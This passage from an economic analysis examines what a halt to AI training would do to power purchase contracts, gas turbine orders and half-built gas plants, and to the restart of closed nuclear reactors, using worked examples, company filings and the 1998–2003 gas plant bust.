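| $60 | Buyer owes $252 million | Buyer owes $2.5 billion |
| $80 | Buyer owes $126 million | Buyer owes $1.2 billion |
| $100 | Nothing | Nothing |
| $120 | Generator owes $126 million | Generator owes $1.2 billion |

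At a market price of $120, the generator gains instead of losing, because it can sell the power for more than the buyer was paying. Under some contracts it would then owe the buyer money, while under others it could keep the gain, particularly if the buyer had defaulted. A buyer in that position would do better to keep the contract and resell the power.

The market price in the formula is a forecast for all the remaining years, but traders quote electricity prices only a few years ahead. The parties would have to estimate the rest, and a $10 difference in the forecast price would change the payment by about $620 million. They would also have to guess how long the halt would last. If everyone expected the price to stay at $60 during the halt and then return to $100, the payment would be about $450 million for a two-year halt and about $1.7 billion for a ten-year halt.

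### The buyer's choices

The cheapest choice is usually to use the power for inference. Most chips freed from training would probably be put to other uses within months, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that it could take longer at some companies. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports figures from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Research took about 80% of the total, compared with the 60% that seemed reasonable for 2025. Spending is only a rough guide to how many chips are used for each, but if the chips are split the same way, serving customers would have to grow fivefold to fill all of them. With demand doubling every six to eight months,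 that would take 14 to 19 months.

The buyer could also resell the power. In the example this would cost $252 million a year, the same as the yearly difference in the termination payment, but the buyer would still have the contract when training resumed. Retail customers such as Amazon often can't resell electricity themselves. Under Amazon's contract, Talen would presumably sell the unused power and charge Amazon for any shortfall below its minimum.

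Assigning the contract means finding another company to take it over. The generator normally has to agree, and it will refuse a new buyer with weak finances unless the old one guarantees the payments. A new buyer also would not willingly pay $100 for power that costs $60 on the market. The old buyer would have to cover the difference, so assignment would save it little unless the new buyer badly needed power at that location. Other AI companies would normally be the most likely buyers, but during an industry-wide halt many of them would have spare power too.

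A negotiated buyout works best when the plant costs more to run than its output is worth. In Posner's example from the coal case, the coal costs $20 a ton to mine, the contract price is $40, and the buyer can get coal elsewhere for $10. If the contract continues, the mine's owner earns $20 a ton and the buyer overpays by $30. If the buyer instead pays the owner between $20 and $30 a ton to end the contract, both are better off and the mine can close. The real mine closed after the verdict.

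Susquehanna is different because its power costs much less to produce than it would probably sell for. The plant would keep running if the contract ended, so a buyout would save no operating costs and would cost Amazon about as much as covering the gap between the contract and market prices. A plant that nobody has started building is more like the coal mine. Suppose the 800 MW plant would cost $90 per MWh to build and run. With a contract price of $100 and a market price of $60, the generator would make $10 per MWh by building it and the buyer would lose $40. A buyout at $25 per MWh would cost the buyer about $158 million a year instead of $252 million, and the generator would earn more than it would by building the plant. Buyouts during a halt would therefore mostly cancel unbuilt plants, while existing plants would sell their power to other buyers.

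The buyer's last resort is to default. The generator can then end the contract, claim the termination payment and draw on any collateral, such as a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from the buyer's parent company. If the buyer is bankrupt, the generator has to claim the rest alongside other creditors. With a $2.5 billion claim, $300 million of collateral and a recovery of 30 cents on the dollar for creditors, it would receive about $960 million and lose more than $1.5 billion. A large technology company would be unlikely to default on one power contract, since its lenders would react badly, but a small data center developer might have no choice.

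### From the AI lab to the power plant

Most AI labs buy little power themselves. A lab rents computing from a cloud company, which may lease its building from a data center developer. The developer or the cloud company buys electricity from a generator or utility. In a halt, the generator could lose money because a lab it had never dealt with stopped paying a cloud company.

Commitments also get longer closer to the power plant. Many of Anthropic's customers can use less or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. Anthropic has committed to buying computing for years, a data center lease often runs for 10 to 15 years, and a PPA can run for 20. Every company in the chain except the power producer therefore relies on renewals or new customers to pay its bills.

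EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, excluding another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. About $448 billion is due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026). That averages about $105 billion a year, compared with $68 billion in annualized revenue based on the third quarter's $17 billion. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss that quarter.

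A halt would not bankrupt Anthropic quickly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has about $131 billion on hand. If revenue levelled off at $68 billion a year, that money would cover the $37 billion annual gap for about three and a half years. This estimate ignores wages and other costs, but the payments probably start below the average and rise later. Serving customers cost Anthropic only about 15% of its revenue in the first half of the year, so that activity is profitable on its own. Anthropic could therefore probably get through a short or medium halt. To survive a ten-year one, it would need much more revenue from existing models or easier terms from its suppliers.

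If Anthropic stopped paying, much of the loss would fall on companies that could bear it. At least $390 billion of its $475 billion in cloud commitments is with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Amazon would owe Talen for its power whether or not Anthropic paid Amazon, and could cover the bill from its other businesses, so a generator such as Talen might lose little.

A generator that relies on a smaller cloud company is in more danger. CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy AI chips and rents them out, has to keep refinancing or extending its debt as it grows. Worland (2026) reports in *Clean Energy Has a Lot Riding on the AI Data Center Boom* that CoreWeave's bond yields soared in October 2026, and reads this as a sign that investors see the build-out as increasingly risky. CoreWeave was already paying around 9% on bonds it sold in 2025. Higher yields make new borrowing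 more expensive, though they don't raise the interest on existing bonds, and a company that can't borrow may be unable to finish a data center. If such a company stopped paying rent, a developer that owned only one site would soon be unable to pay for power. The generator's contract would then be worth little more than its collateral and whatever another customer would pay for the power.

Even the largest buyers carry some risk. Worland notes that Meta, one of Vistra's biggest customers, spent more cash than it brought in during its latest quarter. Morningstar's *Utilities Down on AI Demand Doubts* (2026) reported that shares in power producers fell sharply on November 17 amid doubts about AI demand, with Constellation Energy down more than 3.5%. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it shows that investors expect trouble at AI companies to hurt power producers.

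Company filings warn investors about much of this but don't treat a halt as a separate risk to power contracts. Talen Energy's annual report warns that demand from data centers may fall short and that customers may fail to pay. It lists a recession, a downturn in technology and gains in energy efficiency among the possible causes of lower demand, but not a ban on AI training. Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, except for letting outside evaluators work inside the company. If Anthropic will slow down only together with its rivals, its suppliers should expect any halt to hit their other AI customers at the same time.

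## Gas turbines on order, under construction and on site

A training halt would cancel many gas plants that are still proposals, but few that are well into construction. Most turbines on order would probably go to other buyers, because manufacturers are sold out for years and utilities want the same machines.

### How a company buys a turbine

A gas turbine burns gas and uses the hot, expanding exhaust to spin a generator. Combined-cycle plants, the most efficient kind, also use the leftover heat to make steam for a second turbine.

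The buyer of a gas turbine usually starts with a slot reservation, which holds a place in the maker's production schedule for a nonrefundable fee. It then places a firm order, with an agreed price, a delivery date and a down payment. It makes progress payments as the maker casts the parts and assembles the machine, and has usually paid for nearly all of it by the time it ships. Building the plant takes two to three years, some of it while the turbine is still in the factory.

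Abandoning a gas plant project gets more expensive at each stage. The contracts are private, so the table uses illustrative figures for a $1.2 billion plant whose turbines and generators cost $300 million.

| Stage | Paid so far | Probable loss from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Slot reservation | $15 million | The fee, unless the buyer can transfer the slot |
| Firm order | $45 million | The down payment |
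| Halfway through manufacture | $180 million | Most of the payments so far |
| Turbines delivered, site prepared | $400 million | The site work, plus the gap between the turbines' price and their resale value |
| Plant 70% paid for | $840 million | Everything except what the equipment would fetch, plus contractors' cancellation charges |

If a buyer cancels a turbine order after the maker has ordered parts, the maker may charge more than the buyer has paid so far. It may charge less if another customer wants the slot, as many now do.

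### Backlogs, delivery dates and costs

Buyers worldwide ordered 38 GW of gas turbines in one quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, according to *Rekordquartal!: Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026). GE Vernova reported that its combined orders and reservations rose from 62 GW to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025, and roughly half of that total was reservations. By July 2026 the total had reached 116 GW and the company was taking reservations for 2031, as Martucci reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026).

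The table compares GE Vernova with its two main rivals. Most of the figures come from Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026), which gives two different totals for Mitsubishi. Mitsubishi quoted its delivery dates in 2025, and they have probably slipped since.

| Maker | Under contract, mid-2026 | Delivery of a new order | Yearly output |
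|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | 2031 | 20 GW, with a plan for 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | About three years | 15–16 GW this year |
| Mitsubishi | 32–35 GW | 2028–2030 | Due to double from its 2024 level |

GE Vernova expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). It also expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher than in 2025.

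Turbine makers supply only part of a plant and seldom quote a price for all of it, so the best cost figures come from buyers. The power company NextEra said in 2025 that a new combined-cycle plant would cost about $2,400 per kW, three times the $785 it had paid for one finished in 2022. In September, Anthropic took over another developer's order for about 1.7 GW of smaller gas generators from Caterpillar for $3.4 billion, or about $2,000 per kW, according to a Financial Times story cited by Kennedy (2026) in *Quantifying the AI data centre backlash, in Bcf/d*.

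Many of the gas plants proposed in the United States lack a turbine. The three makers have about 220 GW of turbines under contract worldwide, while Martos counts 378 GW of gas plants in development in the United States alone. Even if every turbine in the backlog went to those plants, almost 160 GW of them would have none. Smaller makers and engine suppliers could supply some of the rest, and some plants under construction already have their turbines.

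### When to finish a half-built plant

An owner should finish a plant if its value when complete exceeds the remaining cost, regardless of how much the owner has already spent.

Suppose the owner of the $1.2 billion plant has paid 70% of the cost and has $360 million left to pay. If the finished plant would be worth $700 million, finishing it would cut the owner's total loss from $840 million to $500 million. If it would be worth only $300 million, finishing it would add $60 million to the loss, and the owner should stop.

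The owner should also count what it could get by selling the unfinished plant. If a buyer would pay $100 million for the turbines and other equipment, the finished plant would have to be worth more than $460 million to justify the remaining work.

By the same rule, if resale is ignored, a plant that would be worth $700 million is worth finishing once the owner has paid 42% of its cost, while one that would be worth $300 million is worth finishing only after the owner has paid 75%.

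Recent sales suggest that $700 million is a reasonable value in a good market for a 500 MW gas plant, which costs $1.2 billion at $2,400 per kW. In 2025 Talen agreed to pay $3.8 billion for two modern gas plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania totaling about 2.9 GW. At the same price per kW, a 500 MW plant would be worth about $660 million. But Talen was buying partly because it expected demand from data centers, so a halt would lower that value. The size of the drop would depend on how much other customers needed the power.

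### Which projects a halt would cancel

Developers would drop proposals without a turbine first, since they would have spent little on them beyond studies and land options. In Kennedy's middle scenario, AI data centers burn an extra 3.8 billion cubic feet of gas a day by 2030, enough to run roughly 23 GW of efficient plants around the clock. In the scenario where local opposition slows the build-out, they burn an extra 1.4 billion, enough for about 9 GW. Both are far less than the roughly 190 GW that developers plan for powering data centers directly, so most of those plants would not be running by 2030 even without a halt.

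Abandoning a reservation also costs little, but a buyer facing a short or medium halt would probably keep it. A two-year halt that began now would end in late 2028, well before a turbine reserved for 2031 arrived. If the buyer in the example cancelled, it would lose its place in the queue to avoid a $285 million balance that isn't due for years. In a ten-year halt, it would have no use for the turbine and would try to transfer the slot to another buyer.

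If an AI company gave up its place in the queue for turbines, another buyer would probably take it. GE Vernova has about 100 buyers of gas equipment, a fifth of them data center operators, according to ServerNews. If those operators held a fifth of the 116 GW, their share would be 23 GW, a little more than a year of the company's current output. The true share could be larger, because data center operators may place bigger orders than average and some utilities order turbines to serve data centers. Still, Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, told investors that demand from US data centers had led many other customers to put off decisions, according to Jaffe. Those customers could come back if places opened up.

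The same would apply to most firm orders. The AI company would lose some of its payments, but the maker would finish the turbine and another buyer would get it sooner. The makers' expansion plans are more vulnerable. An analyst at BNP Paribas said that GE Vernova's increase to 30 GW a year depends on firming up future orders. If a long halt stopped the expansion, buyers would wait longer for turbines after training resumed, even though the halt had canceled few existing orders.

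Owners would finish most plants under construction that had a grid connection and were at least half paid for. If a plant was less than half paid for, some owners would suspend work and wait for a buyer.

### Plants with only one customer

A plant on the grid can still sell power if its data center customer leaves. Entergy's gas plants for Meta in Louisiana, for example, could serve the utility's other customers. An off-grid plant has lines to only one customer, so it is worth little if that customer leaves.

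Amazon is developing a 7.6 GW gas-powered data center in West Texas, one of the largest off-grid projects, according to a Cleanview report that Pomerantz (2026) cites in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*. Microsoft and Chevron are developing a data center of about 2 GW roughly 30 miles away. At full size, Amazon's plant could generate the equivalent of about 9% of the Texas grid's 2023 record demand. At $2,000 per kW, it would cost about $15 billion. Companies accept the risk of building a plant for a single customer because connecting a large data center to the grid can take five to seven years. Pomerantz, who wants data centers to stay on the grid, notes that many off-grid projects are speculative and won't go ahead.

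In a halt, the two West Texas plants couldn't replace their lost demand by supplying each other's customers. That would require a line between them, and both would be losing the same kind of demand at the same time. Oil and gas producers in the area also need electricity, but they get most of it from the grid, and an off-grid plant would need new lines and a substation to connect to it.

If the $1.2 billion plant would be worth $700 million with a grid connection but only $300 million as used equipment without one, its builder would finish it with the connection and abandon it without, even though the costs are the same. Large off-grid projects usually consist of many smaller units, though, so the owner rarely has to decide on the whole plant at once. Amazon could complete enough of its 7.6 GW to power existing models and leave out the rest.

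Off-grid plants that are already running might do better in a halt than their lack of a grid connection suggests. Suppose a company has one site on the grid and one off it, but only enough customers to fill one. Grid power is worth $50 per MWh, and fuel for the off-grid plant costs $25 per MWh. Idling the grid site gains the company $50 per MWh, because it can avoid buying power or resell what it has already bought, while idling the off-grid site saves only $25 in fuel. If the chips at the two sites are equally good, the company should therefore serve its customers from the off-grid site and idle the grid site.

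### Which machines can move

Combined-cycle turbines are scarce, so many off-grid developers use other kinds of turbines and engines, as Pomerantz explains. These are often less efficient but easier to move. The sizes and times below are rough industry ranges.

| Machine | Size of one unit | How easily it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Large turbine for a combined-cycle plant | 200–450 MW | Easily before installation, rarely afterward |
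| Aeroderivative turbine, adapted from an aircraft engine | 30–60 MW | Weeks to months, and faster if it sits on a trailer |
| Small industrial turbine | 5–40 MW | Weeks to months |
| Piston engine | 2–20 MW | Weeks for small units, longer for those bolted to heavy foundations |

An undelivered large turbine is easy to resell, but only for use on a grid with the same frequency, because its speed has to match that frequency. A machine built for the American 60-hertz system can go to Brazil, Saudi Arabia or South Korea, but not to Europe, which uses 50 hertz. Smaller machines often drive their generators through a gearbox, which makes them easier to adapt to either frequency. A large turbine can still be removed after installation, but the owner loses most of the money spent on foundations, pipes, cooling and steam equipment designed for that site.

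Some data centers use gas only as a bridge until the grid connection arrives. xAI ran aeroderivative turbines this way at its Memphis site, without permits. Owners of bridge plants would lose the least in a halt because they always planned to remove the machines, and companies that rent out generators can send them to factories, oil fields or areas with power shortages.

Resale prices would still fall if many AI companies sold at once. Anthropic could take over the Caterpillar order because the original buyer, a developer in San Antonio, never closed the deal. In a halt, Anthropic might have to find a buyer for those generators while its competitors were also selling.

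### The gas plant boom and bust of 1998 to 2003

American power companies have overbuilt gas plants once before. In the late 1990s gas was cheap, many states were opening electricity generation to competition, and a new combined-cycle plant cost about $500 to $600 per kW and took about two years to build. Wholesale electricity prices spiked in the Midwest in 1998 and in California in 2000, which helped convince lenders that the country needed more plants. Merchant generators such as Calpine, Mirant and NRG Energy borrowed heavily and ordered turbines in bulk, sometimes before they had a site.

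From 1998 through 2003, companies added close to 200 GW of gas-fired capacity, equal to about a quarter of the country's total generating capacity at the start. They added some 60 GW in 2002 alone, even though a recession had reduced electricity demand in 2001 and Enron's bankruptcy that December had frightened lenders. Gas prices rose from about $2 per million British thermal units in the late 1990s to more than $5 in 2003, so coal plants could often sell power for less. Combined-cycle plants, designed to run at 80% of capacity or more, averaged about a third in 2003.

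Developers dropped well over 100 GW of planned plants. In early 2003 Calpine arranged to cancel up to 131 gas and steam turbines and took a charge of about $207 million. NRG, Mirant and a generating subsidiary of the California utility group PG&E went bankrupt that year, and Calpine followed in December 2005.

New plants then sold for a fraction of what they had cost. In 2004 Duke Energy sold eight plants in the Southeast, with a combined capacity of 5.3 GW, for $475 million, or $89 per kW. Two years later Entergy bought the 480 MW Attala plant in Mississippi for $88 million, or $183 per kW. Even adjusted for inflation, both prices are far below the $600 per kW that would make the example plant worth $300 million.

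Duke had also suspended work on three half-built plants in the West in 2002. Nevada Power bought one near Las Vegas for $182 million and finished it in 2006. A group of companies bought another, in New Mexico, for $40 million and opened it in 2006. The third, in Washington state, opened in 2008 under a new owner. Duke lost much of its investment, but the buyers had paid so little for the unfinished plants that completing them was worthwhile.

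The surplus took about ten years to absorb. Demand grew for several years, and utilities bought distressed plants instead of building their own. Shale drilling made gas cheap from about 2009, and power companies closed many old coal plants. By 2015 combined-cycle plants were running at an average of about 56% of capacity. Calpine's fleet eventually became valuable again. In January 2025, after data centers had raised expectations of demand, Constellation agreed to buy the company for $26.6 billion including debt.

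### What is different now

Many buyers are again ordering the same equipment based on one forecast, and some depend on lenders who could change their minds. Siemens Energy's shares lost a quarter of their value in three months, according to *Gasturbinen-Boom am Ende?* (2026), although analysts at Bernstein considered investors' fear of an end to the turbine boom excessive. The company's order book, which includes grid equipment and other products, was a record €164 billion in November, according to wallstreetONLINE's *164.000.000.000 Euro an Aufträgen* (2026). Record orders are weak evidence against a bust, however, because turbine makers also had full order books in 2001.

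A stronger reason to expect a smaller glut is that factories can't deliver turbines fast enough to create one as large. American companies added 60 GW in 2002, far more than GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together can now make for the whole world in a year. Manufacturers are also expanding cautiously. Mitsubishi's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said doubling its capacity did not mean the company would immediately seek twice as many orders.

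Many of the buyers are also financially safer. Amazon and Microsoft can pay for an idle plant with income from their other businesses, which Calpine and Mirant could not do. But each idle gigawatt would cost its owner more, because new plants now cost about four times as much per kW as they did in 2000, before adjusting for inflation.

Location could make a future glut harder to absorb. Almost all the plants of the first boom were on the grid, so utilities could buy and use them once demand recovered. According to Kennedy, developers intend half of today's American pipeline to power data centers directly. Some of those plants will also connect to the grid, but one that doesn't could stand idle even while its region is short of electricity.

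### Mothballing a plant

An owner that can't sell its power for more than the cost of running the plant can mothball it, which means shutting it down so that it can restart later. Workers drain the water from the boiler and pipes, then fill them with dry air or nitrogen to prevent rust. They seal the air intake and exhaust, protect the lubricating oil from moisture and turn the turbine's shaft from time to time so that it doesn't bend under its own weight. A small crew checks the equipment and guards the site. The owner also has to keep its permits, gas supply and grid connection, since replacing any of them could take longer than repairing the machinery.

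Upkeep of a mothballed plant costs perhaps $3 to $10 per kW a year, or $1.5 million to $5 million for a 500 MW plant. A well-maintained plant can usually return to service in three to six months. One that has lost its staff or been stripped of parts for other plants may need a year or more. Plants can return even after years of shutdown. The German company RWE mothballed its 1.3 GW Claus C plant in the Netherlands in 2014, two years after finishing it, and brought it back in 2020.

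Few modern plants on the grid would need to be mothballed in a halt, because they could sell electricity and, in some regions, earn capacity payments for being available. Off-grid plants are more likely to be mothballed, as are grid plants in places where AI companies had accounted for nearly all of the expected growth in electricity demand.

For an AI company that owns its plant, the main cost of keeping it is the money it could get by selling. Suppose the company could sell the 500 MW plant for $700 million and would have to pay $1.2 billion for a new one when training resumed. If it invested the $700 million at 8%, it would have about $816 million after two years, almost $400 million less than the price of a replacement. After ten years it would have $1.5 billion, more than enough. If upkeep costs $5 million a year, selling becomes cheaper than keeping the plant at between six and seven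 years. A company that expected a medium halt should keep the plant, and one that expected a long halt should sell it. The wait for a new turbine is a further reason to keep the old plant if the company isn't sure how long the halt will last.

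## Reactor restarts and new reactors

A training halt would probably not stop the restart of three closed American reactors, but it could end many plans for new ones. The restarts are cheap for the amount of power they add, and two of them are nearly finished. Most of the planned reactors don't yet have a license or a firm price.

### The three restarts

The Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) calls the effort to restart three closed plants unprecedented. The plants are Palisades in Michigan, Crane in Pennsylvania (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, next to the reactor that partly melted down in 1979) and Duane Arnold in Iowa. All three closed because their power cost more than the market or their main customer would pay.

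| | Palisades | Crane | Duane Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Holtec | Constellation | NextEra |
| Size | 805 MW | 835 MW | 615 MW |
| Closed | 2022 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Cost of restart | Probably more than the loan | About $1.6 billion | Probably more than the loan |
| Federal loan | Up to $1.5 billion | $1 billion | Up to $1.9 billion |
| Main buyer | Two rural electricity cooperatives | Microsoft, for 20 years | Google, for 25 years |
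| Federal license | Restored in 2025 | Environmental review finished, license changes requested | Under review |
| Return | Fuel loaded, no date given | 2027 | By early 2029 |

Palisades is the furthest along. Workers have loaded the fuel and closed the reactor vessel, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still has to test the safety systems, heat the cooling water, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. The plant has already missed one forecast. In October the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said it might restart by the end of November, according to Carmody and Smith's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026).

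Palisades also has the weakest link to AI. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* includes it among the three, but the plant sells its power to cooperatives that serve homes, farms and businesses across the rural Midwest, and a halt would hardly affect them.

### What a halt would interrupt

As with a half-built gas plant, the owner should continue if the finished reactor would be worth more than the remaining cost of finishing it. A reactor the size of Crane produces about 6.6 million MWh a year. Suppose it costs $40 per MWh to run, more than Susquehanna's $27 because a plant with one reactor can't share its guards and engineers with a second. The price Microsoft will pay is private, but analysts have put it at $100 per MWh or more. At $100, the finished reactor would be worth about $3.9 billion over 20 years at an 8% discount rate.

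If Microsoft stopped buying the power and it sold for $60 instead, the reactor would be worth about $1.3 billion, and finishing it would make sense once Constellation had spent a fifth of the $1.6 billion. At $50, the reactor would be worth $650 million, and finishing it would make sense only after Constellation had spent about 60%. In practice, a halt would be unlikely to release Microsoft from its contract, so Constellation would have good reason to continue at any stage.

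A restart begins with an inspection of the reactor vessel, pipes, cables and turbine. The inspection costs much less than the repairs, and an owner that stopped after it would have little more than a set of reports. An owner without a firm buyer probably would stop there, because inspections can reveal expensive damage. In 2024, inspectors at Palisades found signs of corrosion cracking in more than a thousand steam generator tubes, which carry hot water from the reactor and boil the clean water around them to make steam for the turbine. The plant's closure was meant to be permanent, so there had been little reason to protect the tubes.

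Holtec repaired many of the steam generator tubes by fitting metal sleeves inside them. By July 2026 it had finished the last major projects and was slowly rotating the turbine, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026). Duane Arnold has no steam generators because it makes steam inside the reactor vessel, but NextEra has to replace cooling towers that a windstorm wrecked in August 2020. This work has little resale value because a sleeved tube or a new cooling tower is useful only at its own plant. If a halt began when Constellation had spent half its budget and Microsoft somehow escaped its contract, finishing the restart would still be profitable at a power price of $60 per MWh but not at $50.

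Staff are harder to keep through a pause than equipment. Control-room operators need a federal license for their particular plant, and training for it usually takes well over a year. Crane will need about 600 workers. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, paying them through a two-year pause would cost $180 million. If Constellation laid them off instead, it would have to train a new crew later. An owner that has hired its staff is therefore likely to finish or cancel the project rather than pause it.

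License changes cost much less. An owner that closes a reactor permanently certifies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it has removed the fuel, after which it may not load any more. To reverse this at Crane, Constellation has asked for an exemption and three license amendments, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). All three plants are following the same federal process, according to Larson's *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (2026), so the later two can learn from Palisades. The permissions would remain valid through a short or medium halt. A ten-year halt would outlast the original licenses, which run to 2031 at Palisades and 2034 at the other two. Constellation plans to seek an extension to 2054 for Crane.

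An owner has spent nearly all the money for a reactor project by the time it loads fuel. Holtec began loading fuel at Palisades in late August and stopped in September, when one of the 204 fuel assemblies tilted after the loading machine released it. Engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it. A training halt at this point would give Holtec no reason to abandon the restart, because an idle plant would have most of the costs of a working reactor and no revenue.

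The grid connection is the only part of a restart that another plant could use. Federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). If Constellation gave up on Crane, it could try to transfer those rights again.

Constellation is unlikely to give up on restarting the former Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It says the restart is ahead of schedule, and although it has an interest in sounding confident, federal regulators also expect power by the middle of 2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026).

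Duane Arnold is more exposed to a halt because more of its restart work remains. It received a state certificate in June 2026 and its federal loan in September, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). If the power sold for $60 per MWh and cost $40 to produce, the finished reactor would be worth about $1 billion over 25 years. If the restart cost $1.9 billion, the most that NextEra can borrow under the loan, the reactor would be worth finishing without Google's contract only after NextEra had spent nearly half that amount. Even with the contract, Google and NextEra might both gain from an early buyout that canceled the restart. The government would probably prefer them to finish, because an unfinished reactor earns nothing to repay the loan.

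### Why a running reactor would keep running

An American reactor spends only about $6 per MWh on fuel. Its other costs, mostly for staff, security and maintenance, stay nearly the same when it stops running. A reactor that can sell its power for $40 per MWh therefore loses about $34 for every MWh it doesn't produce. A gas plant that spends $25 per MWh on fuel loses only $15 at the same price. If a halt reduced demand, grid operators would turn down gas plants first and leave the reactors at full power.

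Keeping a reactor idle but ready to run would cost far more than mothballing a gas plant. An 835 MW reactor with running costs of $40 per MWh, including $6 for fuel, would still cost about $220 million a year while idle, or nearly $270 per kW. The gas plant would cost at most about $10 per kW.

An owner could instead close the reactor, remove the fuel and give up the right to operate. That would end most of the yearly cost, but reversing it is expensive. Constellation is paying $1.6 billion to do so at Crane. Closing would make sense only if the owner expected many years of losses, and through 2032 a federal tax credit for existing reactors covers part of any loss when electricity prices are low.

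Duane Arnold's history is a reason for some doubt. In 2018 its main customer, an Iowa utility owned by Alliant Energy, agreed to pay NextEra $110 million to end its contract five years early, and NextEra closed the reactor in 2020. A ten-year halt could cause other single-reactor plants to close in the same way if it kept demand weak while gas was cheap, but a two-year halt almost certainly would not.

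Constellation also plans to add 890 MW by upgrading equipment at its existing reactors, in a $4.3 billion deal with Google (Canary Media, *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*). That is about $4,800 per kW, two and a half times the cost per kW of the Crane restart. Owners usually do such work while a reactor is shut for refueling. In a halt, Constellation could finish upgrading the reactor it was working on and postpone the others.

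### New reactors for Google, Amazon and Meta

Technology companies have announced several gigawatts of new reactors, but their commitments are much looser than Microsoft's contract for Crane. Most of the reactors are small or use designs that no American company has run commercially. They still need some combination of a license, a site, a construction budget and a builder.

In 2024 Google agreed to support up to 500 MW of reactors from Kairos Power by 2035. The first, a 50 MW plant in Tennessee, is planned for 2030. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, has agreed to buy its power. Google also gave another developer, Elementl, early funding to prepare three sites, with an option to buy the power later.

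Amazon has invested more of its own money. In 2024 it led an investment of about $500 million in the reactor designer X-energy, and it is paying for early work on four 80 MW reactors in Washington state. X-energy has reserved factory capacity in South Korea for major components. Amazon and X-energy hope to build more than 5 GW by 2039, but most of that has not been ordered.

Meta announced its main deals in January 2026. It agreed to help fund two TerraPower reactors, which would supply up to 690 MW from as early as 2032, and has rights to the power from up to six more. It also agreed to pay in advance for some of the power from a 1.2 GW campus that Oklo, another reactor developer, plans in Ohio. Prepayment is a firmer commitment than an option, but the companies did not publish the amount.

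So far, most of this money has gone to design, licensing, site studies and shares in the developers, so a halt would strand little physical equipment. A two-year halt that began now would end before any of these reactors is due to open, and Google, Amazon and Meta could easily afford to keep paying for early work. The developers are more vulnerable because they depend on investors who expect rapid growth in demand. If a developer failed during the halt, its license applications and engineers might no longer be available when it ended.

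In a ten-year halt, the companies would probably cancel most of these projects. Suppose a new reactor costs $10,000 per kW and earns $30 per MWh above its running costs for 40 years. At a discount rate of 8%, it would be worth about $2,800 per kW. Unless a buyer will pay more, the owner should finish it only if more than 70% of the cost has already been spent. A new reactor is therefore at risk of cancellation for most of its construction, while a restart soon becomes worth finishing.

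### V.C. Summer

Two unfinished reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina have stood idle for nine years. Their owners were South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G) and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper. A 2007 state law let power companies charge customers for such projects before they produced any electricity. Construction of the two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors, with a combined capacity of about 2,200 MW, began in 2013.

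Delays and cost overruns followed, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017. By then the owners faced a total cost of perhaps $25 billion, and on July 31 they abandoned the project after spending $9 billion. About 6,000 people were working on it, according to the Associated Press (2017). Courts later convicted several former executives of fraud-related crimes. In Georgia, the owners of two identical reactors at the Vogtle plant carried on and finished them in 2023 and 2024, at a total cost of more than $30 billion.

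SCE&G had raised its rates nine times for the project, and its customers had paid about $2 billion. It then asked to collect another $5 billion over 60 years. Dominion Energy, which took over SCE&G's parent company in 2019, agreed to collect $2.3 billion over 20 years instead. The average household still pays $8.20 a month, or 5.22% of its bill, and will for 13 more years, according to the campaign group SRS Watch (2026). The group opposes the charge, but *Here's how much SC power customers are still paying* (SC Daily Gazette, 2024) gives a similar figure from the state's utility watchdog.

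Santee Cooper's share of the debt was $3.6 billion, and in 2020 about 5% of its customers' bills went toward repaying it. Refunds returned only a little of the money. SCE&G's current and former customers shared $121 million, and Santee Cooper's customers received $520 million before lawyers took a large part of it. Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent, agreed to pay Santee Cooper another $976 million, according to Groundbreak Carolinas.

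Santee Cooper's board told managers to preserve the site and equipment while they looked for new partners. World Nuclear News' *Santee Cooper gauges interest in completing VC Summer nuclear plant* recounts that SCE&G gave its interest in the project to Santee Cooper in 2018, and that the NRC ended the licenses in 2019 at SCE&G's request. This left Santee Cooper without permission to finish the reactors. It kept the equipment in storage and spent several years trying to sell the parts.

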